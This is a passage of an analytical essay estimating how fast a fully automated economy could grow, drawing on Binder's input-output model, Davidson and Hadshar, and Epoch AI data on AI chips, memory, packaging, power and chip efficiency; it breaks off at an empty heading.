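As miners use up the best deposits, they have to dig deeper and process more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder models this by raising the amount of capital that mines need. The effect on growth is small because mining is only about 1% of output. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much capital, the baseline growth rate would fall from 0.788 to 0.770. He thinks two to three times as much is realistic for these metals over the first several doublings, and about one and a half times as much for iron. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate by about 0.02.

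Copper is the most worrying common metal. Ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so an economy twice the size would need about 800 million tonnes more. Binder estimates that this would push miners to ore with 0.37% copper, and a fivefold expansion to ore with 0.25%, which takes twice as much rock per tonne of copper as today's. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock rather than in separate grains, and getting them out could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

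A tenfold expansion would take about 7 billion tonnes of new copper at today's rate of use. Estimates of all the copper on land, including undiscovered deposits, come to only 5–6 billion. At one doubling a year, the economy would run into this shortage in little more than three years. Binder proposes switching to aluminium, which is abundant and already carries the current in most overhead power lines. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one but weighs half as much. Engineers already know how to make the switch, but the recipes of 2017 would soon have to change.

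A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Binder's estimates for individual metals don't answer this objection, because the tables group gold and silver with iron. Even a twentyfold increase in capital for that group would leave growth at 0.64, but extraction from common rock would require a far larger increase. The objection is weaker for gold, since most of it ends up as jewellery and bullion, which automated factories don't need. Silver has more industrial uses, including solar panels, and the economy would have to use less of it or find substitutes.

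The Foundation for American Innovation essay makes the broader point that the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times today's GDP. Binder's figures support this for copper. The remaining dispute is over how quickly an economy could switch to other materials.

### Growth without oil

Oil is a harder limit than any common metal, because people burn most of it. They have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels so far, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and that a fivefold expansion would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, more than the recoverable oil that remains. Natural gas could support an economy about eight to ten times as large as today's. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. A commenter pointed out that companies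 already make oil from coal and gas. Binder agreed that substitutes exist, and claims only that today's methods can't continue.

The alternative is to run everything on electricity from other sources. That slows growth, because solar panels, batteries and reactors take more capital to build for the energy they supply:

| Energy supply | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, as now | 0.79 | 11 months |
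| Fossil fuels, with five times the capital for oil and gas | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear, at costs forecast for 2030 | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at costs forecast for 2030 | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 months |

The solar figures are too favourable. The same commenter pointed out that four hours of batteries cannot power an economy overnight, and Binder agreed. A forecast of 2030 costs also assumes some technical progress, so 0.37 fits the premise that technology does not improve better than 0.45 does.

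Binder's overall summary puts growth at 0.59 a year after accounting for depletion and construction delays. That figure accounts for the end of fossil fuels only by doubling the capital that mines and wells need, which lowers growth much less than his own estimates for an electric economy. Starting instead from 0.45 and applying similar delays gives about 0.4 a year, or a doubling in about 21 months. That is still explosive growth, but by a smaller margin than at 0.59.

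### How much would people consume?

All these rates assume that the economy reinvests everything it makes beyond what it needs to replace worn-out capital. Today Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. As a rule of thumb, an economy that reinvests half its output grows about half as fast as the maximum. Binder calculates that such an economy would double every 20 months, as would the goods people receive. But if the maximum growth rate is 0.4, as in the electric economy, reinvesting half gives only about 0.2, which is below the explosive threshold. That economy would have to reinvest nearly two-thirds of its output to reach the threshold.

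Economists have a standard formula for how much people would choose to save, named after Frank Ramsey:

g = (r − ρ) / θ

Here r is the return on investment, in this case the von Neumann rate. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value consumption a year from now, and θ measures how quickly additional consumption becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. Most estimates of θ lie between 1 and 2. In Binder's example, the formula reduces growth from 0.59 to 0.32, a doubling time of about 2.2 years. If plants run only as hard as they do now, growth is 0.23, just short of explosive. These growth figures are unreliable because the estimates of θ come from people who faced returns of a few per cent a year.

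Competition could lead a government that fears its neighbour to save more than the Ramsey formula recommends. If two countries start out equal and can both grow at 0.8 a year when they reinvest everything, but one of them reinvests only half, the other will have more than twice as much industry after two years.

Another commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised the same worry about demand as Erdil and Besiroglu, asking who would be "buying a car every other day". Demand may not limit growth in the first few years. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so at least three doublings of output would be useful.

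Demand for services can also make GDP grow more slowly than physical output. Binder measures physical output, such as tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours, while gross world product weights everything by its price. The weights make no difference if every industry grows at the same rate. But suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on services they want from other people, such as childcare or live music. If output of goods doubles in a year and output of services stays the same, real GDP rises by about 50%. If goods later become so cheap that they account for only a tenth of spending, the same doubling adds 10%. Factories could therefore double every year while GDP growth stayed below 30%.

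### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories, and it would need time to change. In the steel-and-machines example, suppose that 70 of the 100 machines make consumer goods, and people insist on keeping those goods at their present level. The other 30 make steel and machines, and they build 15 new machines a year. Ten of the 15 replace worn-out machines across the economy, which leaves five to expand the core of steel mills and machine shops.

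| Year | Machines in the core | All machines | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 100 | 5% |
| 2 | 42 | 112 | 9% |
| 4 | 66 | 136 | 14% |
| 6 | 112 | 182 | 21% |
| 8 | 202 | 272 | 27% |

The total takes between six and seven years to double for the first time and only about three to double again. Growth speeds up, even though the machines never improve, because the core becomes a larger share of the total. The growth rate levels off near 40% a year.

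Binder did the same for the American economy with 71 industries and consumption held at today's level. Machinery and metals double within months, since they start small compared with what rapid growth would need. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries to grow, because it is already large and takes a lot of capital to expand. He therefore treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size. He finds that electricity output would double in about four years and again in another two.

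Those four years depend on assumptions about how many hours plants run, how long new capital takes to install, and how much output is reinvested. If plants run around the clock and new capital takes no time to install, electricity doubles in 2.4 years. With a half-year delay and half of output reinvested, doubling takes 4.3 years. With a one-year delay and 30% reinvested, it takes nearly seven. Reinvesting more than about 70% does not help, because the capital-goods industries can't expand any faster. Scrapping existing buildings and reusing the parts doesn't help much either, since most buildings are houses or are still in use. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

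Even a small investment would not delay rapid growth for very long. In a simpler version of the calculation, investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate, fully automated industrial sector that reinvests everything it makes. If the share is 13%, about what Americans now invest in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If the share is only 0.1%, output still doubles in about twelve years, because reinvestment soon provides most of the automated sector's growth.

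These calculations start from the point when AI can already do all the work and someone has already developed the robots. The model also assumes a planner who knows in advance which industries to expand and makes no mistakes, whereas real investors might hesitate or build the wrong factories. It groups advanced chip plants, which may be unusually slow to copy, into a broader industry. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), reasonably concluded that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The tables can rule out the claim that factories physically reproduce too slowly for explosive growth, but they don't show whether anyone will fully automate those factories.

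### Faster methods that already exist

The estimate may also be too low because it assumes the production methods of 2017. American companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap, and capital that could double in a year would be too valuable to tie up for decades. Binder therefore recalculated the growth rate assuming other production methods, past or present.

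The most reliable change is to remove what only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. This raises the rate to 0.88 after accounting for construction delays. Other possible gains come from running every plant more like the best ones, using more robots and less machinery, and building things to last for a shorter time. There is little reason to make a building last 30 years if the economy doubles every year, because the economy would be a billion times as large by then and the building would hardly matter. With all these changes, the rate reaches 1.3 to 1.4.

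Returning to older production methods could also speed up growth. Since 1947, American industry has replaced workers with machines, so each worker produces more but each tonne of steel requires more equipment. If labour were free, the von Neumann rate of the 1947 economy would be more than twice that of 2017. Binder lets the model use any mix of methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 products that have changed little enough to compare. Combined with most of the changes above, this gives rates of 1.7 to 1.8. His central range is 1 to 2, or a doubling every four to eight months.

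The upper part of that range is much less certain than the one-year estimate. The AI model Claude supplied the figures for how far designers could cut each type of capital, and no measurements support them. Economists have used small changes in wages to estimate how easily firms switch between machines and workers, but Binder applies their results to a fall in labour costs of more than 90%. He also did not recalculate ore and fuel use under the new methods. If we accept only the removal of offices and other human needs, plus the old methods for products that he can compare tonne for tonne, the rate is 1.12, a doubling in about seven months.

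### Three stages of an industrial explosion

A year before Binder's study, Davidson and Hadshar estimated a similar speed using much rougher methods. In *The industrial explosion* they divide the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that it can advise them as they work. Robots then replace the workers, and factories that need no people build more robots and more factories. In the last stage, which would require technology that does not exist yet, very small machines build things at the scale of atoms, and the stock of machines might double in days or weeks.

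Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. They multiply a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office staff moving into manual jobs. The input-output tables are a reason to doubt this, because making ten times as many cars takes about ten times as much steel and electricity, however well people work, and existing mills and power plants could not supply that much. In Binder's model, running every plant every hour of the year only a little more than doubles the growth rate. Directing human workers better could reduce waste and idle time, but most of a tenfold increase would have to wait for new plants.

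For the second stage, they estimate how long robots would take to double in number with today's physical technology. One method compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the essay says billions, evidently by mistake), so it would take about two years to add as much value as its capital is worth. They expect that AI control could shorten this to about a year. The calculation leaves out the mines and power plants that supply the factories.

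Their other method calculates how long a robot takes to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that works day and night at the pace of the best workers might do six times as much, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes the manufacturer can spread the cost of its factory over many years. If the number of robots is to double every few months, the factories have to double too, and their cost is spread over far fewer robots. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheaper AI labour lowers it to about one year.

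Davidson and Hadshar give about a year in their main text but "a few years" at the end of their appendix. Their agreement with Binder is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting the factory method. They note that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years. Those industries could draw materials, power and workers from an economy many times their size, whereas an automated economy would have to double its suppliers as well.

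## How fast is the number of AI chips growing, and what could hold it back?

AI chips are another product that has multiplied quickly by drawing on a much larger economy. Since 2024, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If quantity is measured by electrical power or spending, roughly 70% to 80% of recent growth came from more hardware and the rest from better hardware. The quantity has therefore roughly doubled every year, which is close to the pace that Binder's automated economy would need. But the industry has achieved this partly by taking capacity from other users, and that capacity will eventually run out.

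### More chips or bigger chips?

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, measured how the largest AI machines grew between 2019 and early 2025. They took the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started work, and fitted a yearly growth rate to each characteristic:

- computing power: 2.5 times
- electrical power: 2.0 times
- hardware cost, after inflation: 1.9 times
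- number of chips: 1.6 times

Computing power is electrical power multiplied by computation per joule, so energy efficiency must have grown by 2.5 / 2.0, or 1.25 times a year. Because the two factors multiply, their shares have to be compared in logarithms:

share of growth from more power = log 2.0 / log 2.5 = 0.76

About three-quarters of the growth came from using more power, and a quarter from more efficient hardware.

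Pilz and colleagues fitted energy efficiency separately and found that it grew 1.34 times a year instead of 1.25. Rounding explains most of the gap. They also report that power doubled every 13 months, or grew 1.9 times a year, and 1.9 × 1.34 is about 2.5. On those figures, power's share is 70%. The 90% interval for power growth is 1.6 to 2.2 times a year, so power's share could be anywhere between about 50% and 86%.

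In their own summary, they instead attribute the growth to two roughly equal factors, 1.6 times as many chips each year and 1.6 times as much performance from each chip. Both splits are correct, but a chip in 2025 was bigger than a chip in 2019. Comparing Summit, the US government machine that led in January 2019, with Colossus, the xAI machine that led in March 2025, shows the difference.

| | Summit | Colossus | Increase |
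|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, 16-bit FLOP/s | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 57 times |
| Chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7.2 times |
| Computing per chip, FLOP/s | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 7.9 times |
| Power | 13 megawatts | 300 megawatts | 23 times |
| Power per chip, including cooling and networks | 470 watts | 1,500 watts | 3.2 times |
| Computation per joule, FLOP | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 6.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

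(A footnote in the paper gives Summit ten times this speed, evidently by mistake, since the text puts Colossus at just over 50 times Summit.)

Each chip in Colossus does nearly eight times as much computation as one in Summit but uses about three times as much power, so its energy efficiency is only 2.5 times as high. If we count chips, we treat the extra power as better hardware, just as we do with the second chip when two are joined in one package.

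Using spending instead of power gives almost the same result. Hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, so computation per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.3, and spending accounts for 70% of the growth in computation.

The computing used in training runs grew even faster than the machines. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.2 times a year for the largest runs. One reason is that developers made runs 1.4 times as long each year. That adds computing without more or better chips, but it can't go on for long. After five years at that rate, a three-month run would take 16 months.

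### How much AI computing exists?

The largest machines contain a small part of the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates the total from sales by the five largest designers, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), these companies had shipped roughly 20 million chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and over 66% of the computing power.

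Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also gives a total of about 20 million, but counts in H100-equivalents. This unit, defined in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, compares a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million. The two totals agree only because chips slower than the H100 happen to offset faster ones, and they will diverge as chips improve. Growth in H100-equivalents therefore reflects both more chips and more efficient ones. The estimates for individual chips are also rough, with ranges that mostly span a factor of two.

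Owners need time to install the chips they buy. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

That might already be enough to start an explosion if the software existed. On Binder's assumptions, one H100 can replace about 16 people, or six or seven at the 40% utilisation that Erdil and Besiroglu assumed. Replacing the 180 million American workers of 2019 would then take between 11 and 28 million H100s. On the high estimate of the brain's computing power, it would take ten times as many, a number that would be reached in two or three years at the current pace. So doubling the number of AI workers every year would probably be harder than getting the first generation.

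The stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, and 2.7 times as much was added that year as in 2024. More recently, Epoch AI estimated that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to the latest entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from November 2026. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold on an index that also counts memory and communication between chips, so arithmetic speed alone may understate how much better the new chips are at that work.

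The split between quantity and efficiency seems to have held up since Pilz and colleagues' analysis. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing rose from about 100,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents over the same period. Power grew 9.5-fold and computing 17-fold, which puts power's share of the growth at almost 80%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI calculated the computing figures from the power figures and an assumed mix of chips.

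Shipments of Google's chips through its supplier Broadcom are a more direct record. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that they rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled. The increase in the number of chips accounted for about 72% of that growth in computing power. One quarter is weak evidence, but counting chips tends to understate quantity, so the 72% share is more likely to be too low than too high.

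### Who is paying, and who is giving way?

The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. If each dollar buys 30% more computing than a year earlier, 70% more spending buys about 2.2 times as much computing, with two-thirds of the increase coming from the higher spending. Computing actually grew somewhat faster, perhaps because the companies spent a larger share of their budgets on AI.

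Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product and 3% of American GDP. Another four years of 70% annual growth would take it above $8 trillion, or a quarter of today's American GDP. In August 2026, a case study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That seems right for the next year or two. But the cloud companies already put most of their operating profits into this investment, and they cannot spend much more without borrowing or much higher revenue.

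The leading developers' computing has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing has roughly quadrupled each year, but OpenAI and Anthropic together still used only 15–20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their computing keeps quadrupling each year while the world's stock triples, Epoch AI calculates that their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their computing could grow no faster than chip production. For it to keep quadrupling, capital spending would have to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI is already speeding up the whole economy.

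Anthropic's 2026 deal with xAI is an extreme case of a company gaining much more computing power without adding to the number of chips in the world. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing that includes all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

### Chips and the machines that print them

An AI chip is a package of several parts. Logic chips do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory feed them numbers quickly enough to keep them busy. A last stage, called advanced packaging, mounts both on a common base. Manufacturers make all of these from wafers, thin discs of silicon. Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each part went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025:

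| Part | Main suppliers | Share that went to the four AI designers | When makers need it, before the chip ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC, about 90% | about 12% | 16 weeks |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | over 90%, by value | at least 8 weeks |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | over 90% | 8 weeks |

Epoch AI infers that memory and packaging were the main limits on AI chips in 2025. AI companies could have bought more logic chips by outbidding phone makers, but they were already getting nearly all the suitable memory and packaging. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* also lists logic as a bottleneck, because all three have been in tight supply since 2023. The two views are compatible because phone makers want the newest logic chips too, so these can be scarce even though AI takes only an eighth of them.

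Making advanced logic chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto the silicon. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all of them, and each weighs around 165 tons. Their supply is probably hard to expand quickly, but it was not the tightest limit on AI chip production in 2025. That year's plants and lithography machines could have made about eight times as many advanced logic chips for AI as they did if every other buyer had given up its share.

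Eightfold growth is three doublings, so if AI's use of silicon doubles every year, it could keep growing for about three years using only the plants that existed in 2025. That is an extreme case, because nobody would get a new phone or laptop. New plants will extend the period, and competition from other buyers will shorten it.

A working plant makes a logic chip 16 weeks before shipment, as the table shows, but building the plant takes years. If a plant takes one year to build, a company that wants to double capacity every year must have as much capacity under construction as in operation. If a plant takes three years, the company needs seven times as much under construction, because capacity has to be eight times as large by the time today's projects open. If a plant takes four years, the company needs 15 times as much.

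### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory is the part in shortest supply. Micron valued the market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, although some of that growth may reflect higher prices. In December 2025, a Micron executive vice president said the gap between demand and supply was the largest he had seen in 25 years in the industry. Epoch AI reports that all three suppliers have effectively sold out and that the shortage is likely to last through 2027.

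Some of the memory that American designers used in 2025 would previously have gone to China. Chinese companies stockpiled memory in late 2024, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that December. New American export controls then closed off the Chinese market. Nvidia's share of world memory consumption rose from about 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025. This was a one-time gain because the controls have already cut off the Chinese buyers.

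The memory companies also supply phones, cars and games consoles. AI demand drove up prices for all of them in 2025. The suppliers can move some production towards AI, but that leaves less memory for those other products.

Packaging has expanded faster than the other parts. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry estimates, which put it at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later, and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The midpoints of these ranges imply that capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024, from a small base, and 1.9-fold in 2025.

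The packaging figures also provide a check on the split between quantity and efficiency. Average packaging capacity in 2025 was about twice that of 2024, while the total computing power of new chips was 2.7 times as high. If nearly all of the packaging went to AI in both years, quantity accounted for about 73% of the growth in computing power. That matches the earlier estimates, even though packaging capacity measures neither electricity nor money.

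### Electricity: what companies have built and what they have announced

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. This is the chips' rated power multiplied by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and other equipment. Including this equipment, each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, the same as at Colossus. If a fifth to two-fifths of the chips were not yet installed, the capacity in use was about 18–24 gigawatts.

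Individual sites are growing at a similar speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of 2.3 times a year.

Researchers disagree about whether electricity will be the limit. Pilz and colleagues projected that if their trends continued, a leading machine in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. They thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but they expected power to be the main constraint, because 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with Epoch AI. Eight months later, other researchers there argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

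The two groups are partly talking about different things. Supplying 9 gigawatts to one site is harder than dividing it among a dozen, and Epoch AI has sketched how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Everyday use of AI is even easier to spread out, because separate requests can go to separate buildings.

Installation times also suggest that memory and packaging were in shorter supply than power in 2025. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May that it needed about three months to put new hardware into service, but by late in the year it needed only weeks. If electricity had been the main limit, chips would have spent longer in storage. But CoreWeave is only one company, and it may have secured its power unusually early.

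Planned capacity is far larger than what is running. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 gigawatts in operation at Abilene, Texas, and six more American sites under construction. Its projected total is over 9 gigawatts by 2029, which would require growth of about threefold a year. OpenAI's total capacity did grow that fast in 2024 and 2025, but it was then adding about a gigawatt a year or less. OpenAI also plans, according to an internal forecast, to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027.

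Very large chip plants and data centres in orbit are also still proposals, not part of today's supply. A very large chip plant would increase the supply of logic chips but would still need lithography machines, memory and electricity. A data centre in orbit could run on sunlight without waiting for a grid connection, but it would need the same scarce chips as one on the ground.

Electricity becomes a bigger constraint the longer the growth continues. If AI's demand doubled every year from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it would reach 960 gigawatts by the end of 2030, about 32 times the peak demand of New York State. Even in Binder's transition to a fully automated economy, the first doubling of electricity output takes about four years. AI's electricity use can double much faster than that only while it is a small share of total output.

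### Would chip plants prevent yearly doublings?

A commenter on the first part of Binder's series had long thought that chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling an automated economy every year with today's technology. The commenter still expected a fairly fast explosion on balance, but was unsure whether a huge increase in spending could make up for the long lead times of such a complicated industry.

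Binder replied that his growth rate is for an economy that already has the best mix of factories, and that chip plants would be a small part of its physical capital even on pessimistic assumptions about cost. If chip plants took longer to build than other factories, the economy could keep more of them under construction. He doubted that chips would block the transition from today's economy, but admitted that he had not looked into it in detail and that the problem might not show up in his tables because they include chipmaking in a broader industry.

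He seems to be right about the money. Epoch AI estimates that the components of all the AI chips the four designers produced in 2025 cost about $53 billion. At constant prices, the components for 16 times as many chips would cost about $850 billion, which is less than the annual rate AI capital spending is approaching in 2026. The plants would add to that cost, as would the projects that companies have to start early because of long lead times. Still, an economy that reinvested half its output could afford all of this.

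An input can be a small share of costs and still be hard to expand. In 2025, memory and packaging were a small part of the cost of a data centre but limited how many chips anyone could install. Buyers had plenty of money and suppliers were expanding, yet the memory shortage will probably last two more years. Binder's formula for construction delays captures the cost of waiting in an economy that has long been growing fast, but not in an industry that learns this year that it needs eight times its present capacity and can't open the first new plant for three years.

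Another commenter asked whether the problem was only with the newest chips. Leading-edge lithography might be hard to expand quickly, but companies could build many more plants for older generations. Huawei has had to do something like this, since export controls cut it off from TSMC. It makes its AI chips through a separate supply chain and accounted for roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025, so this is possible but has been slow so far. Older chips also use more electricity for the same work. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, does about a third as much computation per watt as its B200, from 2024. Relying on chips like the A100 would therefore take about three times as many power plants for the same computation, shifting much of the burden from chipmakers to the electricity industry.

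The problem also depends on how long existing plants can sustain the growth. If AI chip production had stayed at its end-of-2025 level, the stock would still have grown by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. Diverting logic chips from phones and computers to AI could support about three doublings of production, provided memory and packaging kept pace. These supply figures fit fairly well with the first commenter's suggestion that the chip industry might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling instead of the first.

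A shortage of chip plants probably would not prevent an explosion from starting, and the evidence does not suggest that it would hold growth below 30% a year permanently. It could easily cause a pause of a few years after the easy doublings, once AI has taken most of the capacity that now serves other buyers. The length of that pause would depend mainly on how early companies order lithography machines and start building plants, and they would have to place many of those orders before anyone knew that AI could do all the work.

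## How much more efficient can chips become?

New chip plants are slow to open, but computing can still grow in the meantime if each new chip does more than the last. Computation per joule on leading AI chips has risen about 40% a year, and since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computation each year. Conventional silicon can probably reach about 200 times the energy efficiency of the H100. At 40% a year from 2023, that would take until the late 2030s. The laws of physics would allow an improvement of several million times, but engineers don't know how to build chips that would achieve most of it.

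### How fast are chips improving?

According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled every two years. The H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic, and Meta's MTIA chip up to 2.1 × 10¹². Whole supercomputers have improved more slowly. Efficiency rose 2.5-fold in the six years from Summit to Colossus, or only 16% a year. Two machines are a small sample, but the energy efficiency of data centres may not improve as fast as chip specifications do.

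Computation per dollar has risen faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives a gain of 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval: 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI calculated this from the sales and inflation-adjusted prices of 24 chips. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. Computation per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

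Some of the price differences between chips come from profit margins rather than technology. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners' price while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. Lower margins would make computing cheaper, but the savings can't exceed the margins themselves.

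### Where the gains come from

Engineers have improved chips in four main ways, and they cannot repeat all of them.

| Source of improvement | What it saves | Can engineers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors | Energy per switch and silicon per transistor | Yes, but the steps are getting smaller |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | Circuitry, storage and wiring for each number | At most twice more, from 4 bits to 2 to 1 |
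| Specialised circuits | Energy spent on giving instructions | Mostly once for each kind of task |
| Closer packaging of memory and logic | Energy and time spent moving data | Probably a few more times |

A transistor is a tiny switch, and the energy it uses falls roughly with the square of its length, so halving the length saves about three-quarters of the energy. Shrinking saves much less energy in the wires between transistors. Shorter wires use less energy, but the charge each centimetre of wire holds at a given voltage has barely changed since 2007.

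*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that computations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. It also cites a 2022 industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistors shrinks from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If that spacing shrank equally in both directions, a chip of the same area would hold about 1.6 times as many transistors. At the old pace of Moore's law, it would hold more than a hundred times as many after 15 years. Ho and colleagues consider the roadmap pessimistic because much smaller transistors are physically possible.

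Lower precision means storing each number in fewer bits, the zeros and ones that computers work with. AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 16, 8 and sometimes 4, because neural networks tolerate rounding errors well. A simple multiplier multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, so a 4-bit multiplication needs about a sixteenth of the circuitry of a 16-bit one. Storing and moving 4-bit numbers also takes a quarter as much energy. But a number can't have less than one bit, and rounding errors become harder to tolerate long before that limit.

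Specialised circuits can save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction than a general-purpose processor. Hennessy's *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* lists 1.1 units of energy for a 16-bit multiplication and 20–40 units for the control work behind each instruction. If control work takes 30 units, a multiplication with its own instruction uses about 31 units in total. If one instruction starts a thousand multiplications, each multiplication's share of the control work is only 0.03 units and its total falls to about 1.13, a 27-fold saving. Nearly all the remaining energy goes to the multiplication itself, so reducing the number of instructions further would save very little.

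Packaging matters because fetching a number from memory on another chip takes far more energy than using it. In Hennessy's list, one such access takes 1,300–2,600 units, more than a thousand times the energy of the multiplication. The figures date from 2016. AI chips reuse each number many times, which spreads the energy of fetching it over many calculations. Placing memory closer to the arithmetic circuits reduces that energy further.

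Holding the number format constant helps separate the repeatable gains from the rest. An older Epoch AI analysis found that the energy efficiency of machine-learning chips in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every three years, or grew 26% a year. The leading chips improved by 40% a year, which suggests that about two-thirds of their growth would have happened without narrower number formats and the circuits built for them. This split is approximate because the two growth rates come from different samples of chips.

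### The research cost of Moore's law

Even the repeatable gains have needed more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared growth in the number of transistors on a chip with the research effort behind it, which they measured by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

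The research effort needed to keep up the same pace rose 18-fold over about 43 years. That is nearly 7% a year, or a doubling roughly every ten years. If the same trend applied to energy efficiency, chip companies would need about three times as many researchers after another 16 years of steady progress. They could afford this if their sales kept growing as fast as they are now. But the cost could rise faster as transistors approach the size of a few atoms, and we can't tell from the historical trend whether it will.

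### Has the improvement already ended?

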